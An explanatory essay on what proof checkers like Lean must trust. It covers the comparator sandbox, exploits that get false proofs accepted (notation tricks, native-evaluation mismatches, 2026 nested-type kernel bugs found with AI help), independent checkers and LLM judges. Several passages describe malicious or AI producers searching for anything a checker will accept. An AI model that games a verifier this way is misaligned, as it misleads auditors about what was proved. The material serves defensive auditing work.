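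A team helps auditors by publishing what its proofs omit. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the operating system kernel seL4, lists 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly in the kernel. Its 200,000 lines of proof cover 7,500 of the lines of C, but not the assembly or the 1,200 lines of C that start the system up. These figures are for the original proof, which has since grown.

### Lean's levels of checking

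The Lean reference manual describes four increasingly strict ways to check a proof. Which one to use depends on whether the proof's producer is honest or malicious. An honest producer is trying to write a valid proof but may make mistakes or run into bugs, whereas a malicious one may try to mislead the reader or attack the system. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-written proofs and programs in the malicious category.

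| Check | New protection | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The statement expresses the intended claim; the authors of imported libraries are honest and use no unsound axioms |
| Listing the axioms | Catches unfinished proofs anywhere among the theorem's dependencies, and added axioms | The statement expresses the intended claim; the library authors are honest |
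| Re-checking with lean4checker | Catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted theorems, and programs that add theorems without checking them | The stored files are well formed; no library author has compromised the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator with an external checker | Catches actively malicious proofs, and bugs that affect only one of the checkers | The trusted statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and Lean's logic are all sound; no bug affects every checker at once |

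The check marks mean that Lean has translated the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and treats the gap as an axiom, so a theorem that uses somebody else's unfinished lemma still gets its check marks.

An auditor can find any extra assumptions behind a theorem by listing the axioms it depends on. An ordinary theorem should depend on at most three: the axiom of choice, a rule that treats equivalent propositions as equal, and a rule about grouping objects that count as the same. Any other axiom is not necessarily false, but the auditor has to find out what it assumes.

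In Lean, tactics and other user programs run in the same process as the kernel, so they can use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. In a discussion between Lean developers (Adjedj and Ullrich, 2023), Sebastian Ullrich called this arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute soundness", and Arthur Adjedj wanted to force every addition through the kernel. The tool lean4checker addresses the problem by re-checking the theorems that Lean stored on disk, using the kernel in a fresh state.

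lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the files it reads, so someone could attack it with a deliberately malformed one. Building somebody's library also runs that person's code, which may have altered the computer before the check begins, in which case no check on that machine could be trusted.

Lean4checker also takes no account of which theorem the auditor expects. This mattered in 2025, when a prover model from the AI company DeepSeek triggered a bug in Lean. According to *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), the bug let a theorem skip the kernel even though its proof used only ordinary tactics. People had believed that skipping the kernel required specially written code. Several users thought DeepSeek should have run lean4checker, but Rute pointed out that this wouldn't have been enough, because lean4checker doesn't check that the theorem is in the file at all.

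Rute proposed an official tool that would compare each submitted proof with a trusted copy of the statement. He also noticed that Lean's users disagreed about whether the command that lists axioms was part of the TCB or just a convenience. Until they agreed, nobody could give a definite size for Lean's TCB.

### Comparator, step by step

Comparator makes the kind of comparison that Rute wanted. The auditor writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a gap where the proof belongs. The producer supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

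1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, where programs can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build directory.
2. In another sandbox, it exports the result as plain data.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It confirms that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that every definition the statement uses is also the same.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on a list that the auditor has approved.
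6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the auditor has chosen this option, through nanoda.

The producer's code runs only in step 3. From step 4 onwards, Comparator works with data, so a tactic can no longer interfere. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's own library files directly, because a sophisticated attacker could use them to attack the program that opens them.

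The project's configuration and everything the challenge file imports must be trustworthy. The auditor must not have compiled the solution on that computer beforehand, since doing so might have altered the challenge, and must not run the check with administrator rights. The sandbox program, landrun, must also work, and it relies on the operating system and the hardware. The recommended command for running comparator includes a workaround for a known weakness in landrun that a later version of Linux is due to fix. An auditor who prefers not to trust the sandbox can obtain a prebuilt copy of the solution, provided that obtaining it did not compromise the checking machine.

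When nanoda checks a proof in addition to Lean's kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. A proof could still exploit a different fault in each, and Lean (2026) reported a kernel fault in July that comparator didn't stop.

Full checking also takes time. In the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey argued that replaying everything suits a high-profile result or part of a paper, but not the training of an AI model or automatic grading on a website. People who train models or run grading sites are likely to choose a faster and weaker check. An auditor therefore learns little from a report that Lean "verified" a proof unless the report also gives the level of checking.

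### Letting the compiler vouch for a calculation

A proof often involves a long calculation, such as the 168 divisions that show 1,000,003 to be prime. Lean's kernel can do this arithmetic by applying the rules of the logic, but larger calculations may be too slow. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and gives the kernel the result as an axiom.

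The kernel doesn't check that result, so the TCB now includes Lean's compiler. Lean's libraries also make the compiler replace some definitions with faster code, often written in C or C++. This code is in the TCB too, because nothing proves that it agrees with the original definitions. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's discussion, counted hundreds of such replacements and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct. He added that Lean's compiler is much more complicated than its kernel. The C compiler also has to be trusted, and it had recently caused a problem by removing an infinite loop as unnecessary.

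Lean's developers consider native evaluation generally trustworthy inside certain standard tactics, where the extra trusted code is larger than the kernel but fixed and vetted. But if users apply it freely, every replacement in every imported library becomes part of the TCB.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a low-level function in Lean whose compiled code didn't match its logical definition, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). The function cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an absurdly distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The engineers could therefore use the definition to prove that the piece was empty, and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas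 Anthropic's complete formal proof has 13 million.

The editor showed blue check marks beside the false proof, but the axiom list revealed the problem. It had a fourth entry, an axiom introduced by native evaluation. Comparator would have rejected the proof at step 5 unless the auditor had approved that axiom. The kernel was working correctly, but it had accepted a false axiom from outside.

The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report. They made the two versions of the function agree five days after the report.

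Versions of Lean up to 4.28 record all native evaluation under one general axiom. Since version 4.29, the standard tactics add a separate axiom for each calculation, so an auditor can see how many results came from compiled code and examine them one at a time. An external checker can't verify these results because it has no access to Lean's compiler. An auditor who needs an independent check has to ask the producer for a proof that avoids native evaluation.

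A paper can also state what has to be trusted for each theorem. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* concerns hardware that hides secret values during encryption. An earlier study by the same group ran 363 queries about one small case through both z3 and cvc5, and the solvers never disagreed. The new paper proves the main results for every case with only Lean's kernel as trusted code. One result, about the encryption standard ML-KEM, also depends on the compiler, and the paper lists that separately.

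### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Rute gave an example that needs no compiler fault. In Lean, authors can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication, which makes "1 + 0 = 0" true because one times zero is zero. The theorem passes a normal build, the axiom listing and lean4checker, and Lean displays it as "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel is correct to accept it, because it checks the definition behind the plus sign rather than the sign itself.

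Comparator catches this trick if the auditor's challenge file uses ordinary addition, because the definitions no longer match at step 4. It can't check whether the challenge expresses the right claim. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who announce new results, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it after a famous conjecture. A proof of that statement then looks like a proof of the conjecture. The guide also warns against confusing a statement with its proof, since an author can define and name the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it.

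For well-known results, an auditor can often use a statement that others have already examined. Mathlib contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and its maintainers have confirmed that these match the mathematics. This saves a lot of work on a proof of 13 million lines, because the auditor needs to understand only the statement and its definitions and can leave the proof to the checkers. According to the guide, a Lean expert should confirm statements that aren't in Mathlib.

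Some challenges ask the producer for an answer as well as a proof. An auditor might ask for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and comparator would accept 38. With an open conjecture, the auditor might ask for an answer, "true" or "false", and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The producer can then give the conjecture itself as the answer. The proof is valid, because any statement is equivalent to itself, but it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Lean's developers therefore advise auditors to have a person or another program examine every answer that a producer supplies.

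Software specifications have similar gaps. Voss imagined a homework assignment to write a program that, given any number, returns a larger prime. A student could satisfy the formal requirement with a program that runs forever, because it never returns a wrong answer. The teacher assumed the program would finish but didn't write that down.

To rule out such problems, the auditor has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. Some external checkers help by printing the statement in a raw form that custom notation can't affect. A short kernel doesn't reduce the amount of reading, and the auditor can't start until someone has stated the claim formally.

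### Faults outside the proved part

In early 2026, AI agents translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described the new library, lean-zip, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. By itself, this guarantee is weaker than it seems, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method. By June, slides from Lean (2026) gave a revised theorem in which the user sets the size limit.

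Kiran Gopinathan decided to attack the library. In April 2026 *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, described the experiment. Gopinathan removed the theorems and the documentation so that an AI agent, Claude, wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs they found two faults:

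- Lean's runtime miscalculated the memory needed for an extremely large request. It could set aside a few bytes and then write far more data than would fit. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- Lean-zip's archive reader believed the size that a file claimed for its contents. A tiny file could claim an enormous size and make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip.

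The runs found no memory faults in the verified code, which is encouraging, but the proofs may be only part of the reason. Lean rules out many memory errors even in unverified programs, and Claude mentioned the type system in its own assessment. The experiment had no unverified Lean program of similar size for comparison.

Readers on Hacker News disagreed about whether the title was fair. Some argued that both faults lay outside the proof, so Lean had "proved" exactly what it claimed to. Others replied that users run the whole program and don't care which layer crashes. Both sides have a point because they are judging different claims. The theorem about compressing and decompressing remains true and will need no change once Lean's developers repair the runtime. But a company that installed lean-zip because it was "verified" would have been exposed to both faults. An auditor has to ask which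 functions the theorems cover and what those functions run on.

Earlier tests of verified software had shown a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to compare the results from different compilers, and reported more than 325 bugs across them. In CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct, they found none in the verified optimisation stages, as Gopinathan notes, but some in the unverified front end.

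Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most came from wrong assumptions where verified code met unverified code, for example about how the network or the file system behaves. Some bugs crashed servers or gave users incorrect results.

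In these studies, testers found few or no faults in the proved parts but found real ones in the parts next to them, so an auditor with little time should start where the proved parts meet the rest of the system. The studies can't show how common such faults are overall, because each covers only a few programs.

### What a line count measures

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* counts lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments, to measure the effort needed to examine, understand and trust a program. The count doesn't measure how many faults the program has, and a rough calculation shows why even a small kernel may contain some.

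If programmers leave one defect in every 1,000 lines, a 5,000-line checker would have five defects on average. If defects occur independently, the chance that it has none is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. For HOL Light's 430 lines, the chance is about 65%. These results depend heavily on the assumed defect rate. pqnelson's *On Kernel Size* uses 20 defects per 1,000 lines, a figure that programmers share informally.

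| Code | Lines | Expected defects at 1 per 1,000 lines | Expected defects at 20 per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light kernel | 430 | 0.43 | 8.6 |
| nanoda, at de Moura's upper limit | 5,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Lean's own kernel | 20,000 | 20 | 400 |

Neither rate comes from measurements of proof kernels, which skilled people write slowly and many others test. Researchers have proved HOL Light's kernel correct, so an average for ordinary software is probably far too pessimistic for it. Many defects also don't affect soundness, but make the checker crash, run slowly or reject a valid proof. An auditor therefore can't use the count to predict how many soundness bugs there are, or to assume there are none.

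An auditor can read a small trusted part in full. At an assumed pace of 100 lines an hour, reading HOL Light's kernel takes about four hours, nanoda 50 and Lean's kernel 200. A solver of 300,000 lines would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and its developers would have changed it long before the reader finished. Nanoda is small enough that several people can independently read it or write their own version, as the entries in the Lean Kernel Arena show.

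Some lines are also harder to understand than others. *Let there be HOL Light* fits the core of a similar prover onto about a page, but its stated aim is to reduce how much the reader has to think, which isn't the same as using the fewest lines. Developers of a proof assistant may also have good reasons for a larger design. Agda is a proof assistant without a small core language, and one of its developers wrote in *Small Kernel* (2019), on the Agda mailing list, that some of its features would have been much harder to build with such a core.

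None of this applies to the parameters of a learned model. A reader can compare a line of code with what the program is meant to do, and in a checker can often tell that a particular line is wrong and explain why. A single parameter usually has no meaning that anyone can judge separately. Nobody can say what a defective parameter would look like, so there is no known rate of defects per parameter.

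Counting the lines of the program that runs the model doesn't help either, because the count leaves out the parameters, which determine the verdict and are stored in a data file. The program itself mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, so it may be as short as a proof kernel.

Whether a data file belongs to the TCB depends on whether anything checks it, not on its size. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 GB, about as much as the Mathlib export file. A checker tests every step in the Mathlib file, so an error there leads to a rejection. If the model is the judge, the verdict depends on parameters that nothing has checked, so all 6 GB belong to the TCB.

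## When a small checker accepts a false proof

The clearest evidence of a soundness bug in a proof kernel is that it accepts a proof of False, the formal statement that is never true and implies every other statement. In 2026 several people used AI models to attack the kernels that mathematicians rely on, and some of them succeeded.

### Faults that came to light in 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in the kernels of several proof assistants. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, the independent checker that comparator can run alongside Lean's own, and one in lean4lean, another checker for Lean. Stérin cautioned that the counts don't rank the systems, because the expert tips behind the searches were unequal. Rocq's kernel may have more faults than Lean's, or the search there may have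 had better tips.

The clean result for Lean's official kernel lasted about four months. In July Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the kernel didn't check one kind of definition for stray variables. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, a malicious program could use this fault to prove any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator was unaffected because it replays the proof as plain data.

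The next fault did affect comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in almost a century.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the fault on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The forum user skybrian posted long extracts from de Moura's account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

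The false proof depended on two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel lacked a check in its handling of nested types. A nested type contains itself inside another type, like a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify a type's name in a different construction. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean fault.

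Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had just become strong enough to find such faults. Both explanations could be true. An ordinary user would probably never have run into the Lean fault, because the part of Lean that translates typed text into formal statements catches the bad input. A producer could reach the fault only with a program that passed a declaration straight to the kernel.

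Further repairs followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth may fix another. The other six tighten or tidy checks and have no known effect on soundness.

| Kind of flaw in Lean | First release with the fix | Did it affect comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in one kind of definition | 4.32.1, 22 July | No |
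| Unchecked parameters in nested types | 4.32.2, 28 July | Yes |
| A fault in the module system | 4.33.0, 10 August | No |
| Failure to recognise that some types may be propositions | 4.33.0, 10 August | Yes |
| Clashes with names the kernel generates for nested types | 4.33.0, 10 August | No |

A false proof that uses either of the two faults that affected comparator still passes when Lean's kernel replays it from exported plain data. An auditor who also ran a sound external checker would have been safe from both faults. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits found doesn't belong in the table because the kernel wasn't at fault.

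### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will accept about one false proof in a million. This calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, because an author who doesn't know a proof is wrong isn't designing it to exploit either checker's faults.

A producer trying to get a falsehood accepted can make another attempt after every rejection. If its attempts were random, a million of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past both checkers. At one attempt per second, that takes less than twelve days. Against a single checker, a thousand attempts would give the same chance in 17 minutes. The second checker makes the search a thousand times longer, which is useful but may not be enough against a machine that can keep trying for days.

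A real search needn't be random either, since the source code of both checkers is public and an AI model can read it to look for missing tests. Each checker also gives the same result every time it checks a given file, so the "one in a thousand" describes the mix of files that people happen to submit. A determined producer can succeed only if there is a file on which both checkers fail. The producer has to find such a file only once, and may then be able to prove any statement by the same method.

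Kumar's proof was a file of this kind. It was easy to combine the two unrelated faults in one proof because Lean's kernel skipped part of the proof, so a producer could fill that part with whatever nanoda would wrongly accept. The Lean project warned that the same trick could combine the kernel fault with other unrelated bugs in an external checker. A missing check is therefore worse for a pair of checkers than the multiplication suggests.

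The second checker still had value, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel works as long as users keep both programs current. An auditor who reads "passed two kernels" therefore has to find out which versions were used, and may have to re-check results that older versions accepted.

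Multiplying two checkers' failure rates gives the wrong answer when one checker copies the other's code. Lean4lean had the same nested-type fault as Lean's kernel because its code for such types is a port of the official code. If two checkers each accept one false proof in 1,000, and the second shares half of the first one's failures, together they accept at least one in 2,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. An auditor therefore gains far more from a slow checker written independently than from a fast one that reuses the original's code.

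### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena offers the best evidence about how such checkers fail, because it runs all of them on the same files. The 28 November 2026 copy of its test suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs, and 30 corner cases that the organisers let checkers either accept or reject. Two checkers can disagree about a corner case without either being faulty.

A checker can also decline a test because it lacks a feature, crashes or runs out of time. The Arena doesn't count a declined test as an error. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid proofs they rejected. The table gives the results for eight of the 36 entries.

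| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |
| kiota | 95 / 0 / 2 | 147 / 0 / 3 |
| con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| evmlean | 86 / 0 / 11 | 106 / 0 / 44 |
| lean4lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 |
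| nanoclo-fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |

Evmlean shows why declined tests should be counted separately from errors. It is written in Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain, where computing resources are scarce. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* explains that the checker declines any proof that exceeds its budget. It declined 55 tests and got none wrong. Adding declined tests to errors would rank it far below nanoclo-fortran, which declined only two tests but accepted six false proofs. An auditor can take a declined proof to another checker, but has no reason to recheck a false proof that passed.

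Of the 36 entries, 25 gave no wrong answers. Lean4lean and a checker written in COBOL rejected some valid proofs but accepted no invalid ones. The other nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote one of these nine, vow-lean-kernel, in a new programming language called Vow. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs in the tests.

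A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone can download nearly all of the tests, so developers can repair their checkers until they pass. Many of the invalid proofs probably come from faults that were already known. One invalid proof uses a nested type with an unused parameter, as the Collatz disproof does, and only one entry, metalean-fast, still accepted it in November. The suite is good at catching known mistakes in new checkers, but it can't show how many other mistakes remain.

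There are also fewer independent checkers than entries. Seventeen entries fall into seven groups with shared names. Kefir and kefir-wasm, for example, have the same version number. If each group is one project, there are at most 26 projects. Lean4lean derives from the official kernel, which lowers the number of independent checkers further. Thirteen entries are in Rust, so a fault in the Rust compiler could affect all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one of these, kiota, as a from-scratch kernel and "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that its author expected doubts about its origin. If the same AI model helped to write several others, they may share the model's typical mistakes.

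The results hint that some checkers share an origin. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in three different languages (Lean, Rust and assembly), but they declined exactly the same nine tests. Mathgraph and sokonanoda have unrelated names, but the Arena lists the same speed for both, relative to the official kernel, on eight of the suite's nine library and project files. Neither pattern proves a common origin, but an auditor who wants two independent checkers would be wise not to pick both from the same group.

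Wrong answers overlap too. The nine entries that accepted invalid proofs did so 29 times in total. If those errors had been spread at random over the 97 invalid tests, they would have hit about 25 different tests, but they hit only 14. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, and six errors would land on a single test by chance less than one time in a thousand. Some of the overlap comes from closely related entries, since metalean-fast accepted all four of the invalid proofs that metalean-slow accepted. But the six entries that accepted the same proof are named after four different projects, so separate authors apparently found the same rule hard to get right. That rule again concerns nested types.

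Using several checkers takes little computing time. The four fastest entries together took just over five minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, less than a sixth of what the official kernel needed. The greater burden is that an auditor who demands agreement from every checker has to investigate by hand each valid proof that any of them fails to accept. Lean4lean's seven wrong rejections, for example, include a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler, which kiota declined.

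### Checkers with a proof of their own correctness

Carneiro argues in *Lean4Lean* that tests seldom catch soundness bugs, because these bugs tend to occur where the developer never imagined an error. He names two further safeguards, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about the program in the same language.

The project has done less for independence than Carneiro's paper suggests. The paper presents lean4lean as an independent reimplementation, but Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, describes it as derived directly from the official C++ code and "not really an independent implementation". The July fault settled the matter for nested types. Its main value therefore lies in the verification, which has three parts:

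1. A definition, in logic, of the rules that a valid proof must follow.
2. A theorem that the checker accepts only what those rules allow.
3. A theorem that the rules themselves never lead to a contradiction.

All three are incomplete. Carneiro has defined the core rules and proved some of their basic properties, such as that a valid step stays valid when unused assumptions are added. He has also proved that some representative functions in the checker follow the rules. The largest theoretical gap is in inductive types, which include the whole numbers, lists, trees and nested types. The checker accepts or rejects declarations of these types, but the formal rules don't yet specify which declarations are valid. So the finished part of the proof couldn't have caught the fault behind the Collatz disproof. The work did lead Carneiro to a different soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

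For the third part, mathematicians have a soundness proof for Lean's rules on paper, but nobody has yet formalised it on a computer, according to a 2026 POPL talk abstract, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*. The proof also predates some features of Lean 4. Carneiro warns that nested types and a new rule about records change the theory enough that his earlier argument no longer applies directly, although later work by Ullrich covers some of the changes.

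Con-leche and con-ron also have correctness proofs. Neither gave a wrong answer in the Arena, and the nine tests they declined are consistent with a cautious design of refusing what they don't support. An auditor who wants to rely on the proofs as well as the test results has to read the theorems, because they may cover all of Lean's rules or only some. The program that runs also has to match the one in the theorem. For a checker written in Lean, that means trusting Lean's compiler. For con-ron, which is written in Rust, it means trusting either a formal description of how Rust programs behave or a translation between the two languages.

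Proving a Lean checker correct in Lean is somewhat circular. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of False, it will also accept a proof that a faulty checker is sound. An honest author would be unlikely to use the July fault by accident, because it took specially constructed input, but a malicious author could use it deliberately, and the result would look just like a real correctness proof.

One remedy is to check the correctness proof with other kernels. The Arena tests all the checkers on con-leche, exported as a 669 MB file. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted the file, including con-leche itself, seven declined it, and two wrongly rejected it. If the file contains the correctness theorem, all 27 would have had to accept a false version, which could still happen if they share a fault.

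An auditor can further reduce the circularity by using a different proof assistant with a different logic. Kumar, who later published the Collatz disproof, pointed to Milawa, a theorem prover that verifies its own extensions, in a mailing-list thread with Schmalz. Milawa runs on Jitawa, which researchers proved correct in HOL, a separate proof assistant. The proof also covers the runtime, while most verified checkers rely on an unverified runtime.

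Checking always depends on an assumption about the logic. Lean can prove that a checker follows Lean's rules, but because of Gödel's theorem, which also limits HOL Light, trust in those rules has to come from outside Lean. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino compare Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this stronger set theory is.

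Bresolin and Mamino prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture or Fermat's Last Theorem, is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in the stronger set theory. Many set theorists consider that theory's assumptions safe, so an auditor who has time to check only the code or the logic should check the code. All the kernel faults of July 2026 were programming errors. De Moura stressed that the nested-type fault was a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

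### Whether smaller kernels have a better record

The Collatz affair revived an old dispute about how to build a kernel. Paulson responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He declined to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he acknowledged that a very serious new one might turn up the next day. But he thought the affair had lessons for kernel design.

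HOL Light's kernel has no rules for recursive functions or nested types. Programs outside the kernel build them from simpler notions, and a bug in one of those programs, like a bug in a tactic, cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel examines each new type itself and generates the rules for reasoning about it, so a bug there can make False provable. Paulson suspects that proof objects are the reason for putting this work in the kernel, since the systems that keep them are the ones that seem to need so much there.

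Lean's kernel can evaluate a recursive function directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify every step of the evaluation with a basic rule. This makes long calculations slower in HOL Light and would make recorded proofs of them much longer. Moving features like direct evaluation out of Lean's kernel would lose some of the time and storage that its designers saved.

Lean's history favours Paulson. Carneiro reports that nobody filed a soundness bug against the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers kept a C++ kernel but added nested types, built-in projections (a way to read one field of a record) and fast arithmetic on large numbers, mostly for speed. These changes introduced soundness bugs. The two faults behind the Collatz disproof were in nested types and projections, and the Arena test that six checkers got wrong also involved nested types. These cases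 suggest that soundness depends more on particular features than on the number of lines of code.

Lean 3 isn't a clean comparison, however, because it had fewer users and nobody could use a 2026 model to search its kernel. The number of reported bugs depends on how many people look and how hard they try, so a small kernel could have a clean record simply because few people have examined it. Two of the five faults in the August table became known in July, and the other three had fixes within two weeks of the Collatz report, when the kernel was under intense scrutiny. Metamath's rules are simpler than those of any kernel in this debate, yet someone who read its verifiers found soundness bugs in a couple of the major ones and suspected that few others had studied the code.

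LCF systems also depend on the language they run in, as Adams showed for HOL Light. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, reports that a popular response to the known exploits is to tell users to avoid them. This is fair advice for an honest mathematician, but it doesn't protect against a producer that wants to cheat. Making even a small set of rules run faster can also introduce errors. Isabelle checks proofs in parallel by letting one proof rely on the promise of another, and according to an anecdote among its users, the first version accepted a proof that relied on its own promise.

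De Moura trusts several kernels rather than one very small one. After the July report, Lean's developers promised to invest in more tests, more hardening and more independent checkers. The Collatz disproof partly supports this approach, because it needed a fault in each of two kernels and one of those faults already had a fix. It also shows the approach's main weakness, since both kernels failed on the same file. Every new Lean checker has to reproduce the same complicated features, and the Arena's entries tend to fail together on those features.

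The two strategies are compatible. A logic with few rules makes each additional checker easier to write and review, as Metamath's collection of verifiers suggests. Lean's developers can't easily switch to such a logic now. Carneiro notes that changing the rules would heavily burden existing users, and he doesn't recommend it.

A fair comparison would give the same model equal time and equally good advice on HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Stérin's search in March came closest, but the advice was unequal, so the question remains open. For now, the case for smaller kernels rests on a plausible mechanism and the history of Lean's added features, and no count of bugs per system is reliable enough to settle it.

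Paulson has also questioned how much soundness bugs matter. In the thread with Schmalz, he wrote that he had seen unrealistic models spoil many pieces of work but had never seen a soundness bug do so. His experience came from people trying to prove true things, and it probably still holds for them. It is less reassuring about AI systems that search for anything a checker will accept. Gopinathan exposed Kumar's claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture within three days, but such a claim was bound to attract experts, and a false lemma deep in an ordinary library would attract far fewer.

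## A learned judge as the trusted part

All the checkers described so far, sound or not, test formal statements, but most claims that people want checked have not been formalized. Nobody has written axioms for a fair legal judgment or a harmless reply to a medical question, and mathematicians still write nearly all their proofs in ordinary prose. When there are too many of these claims for experts to read, people usually use a learned judge instead, which adds the whole model to the trusted computing base (TCB).

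### How a model reaches a verdict

The judge is typically a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) includes such a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The prompt contains a mathematical problem, a proof that another model wrote, and grading rules, such as which theorems the proof may use without proving them. GPT-5.4 has to write an analysis and end with the word "correct" or "incorrect", which ordinary code can then extract and record as the verdict.

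A language model writes its analysis one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Two runs on the same proof may therefore end in different verdicts, so some operators combine several runs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs pass it.

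Many judges give a score, usually from a rubric that lists criteria or describes what each mark means. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 means a proof with only minor gaps in its presentation, and it counted 0.9 or more as a pass. Other judges pick the better of two answers or compare an answer with a reference solution.

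| Trusted part | What a fault there could do |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | Produce a wrong verdict on some inputs, with no line that anyone could point to |
| Training data | Teach the model to reward the look of a good answer |
| Prompt and rubric | Make the standard stricter, looser or different from the intended one |
| Settings | Change the verdict through the temperature, the number of runs or the voting rule |
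| Surrounding software | Show the model the wrong material or misread its verdict |
| Provider | Run a different model from the one it names, or change the model without notice |

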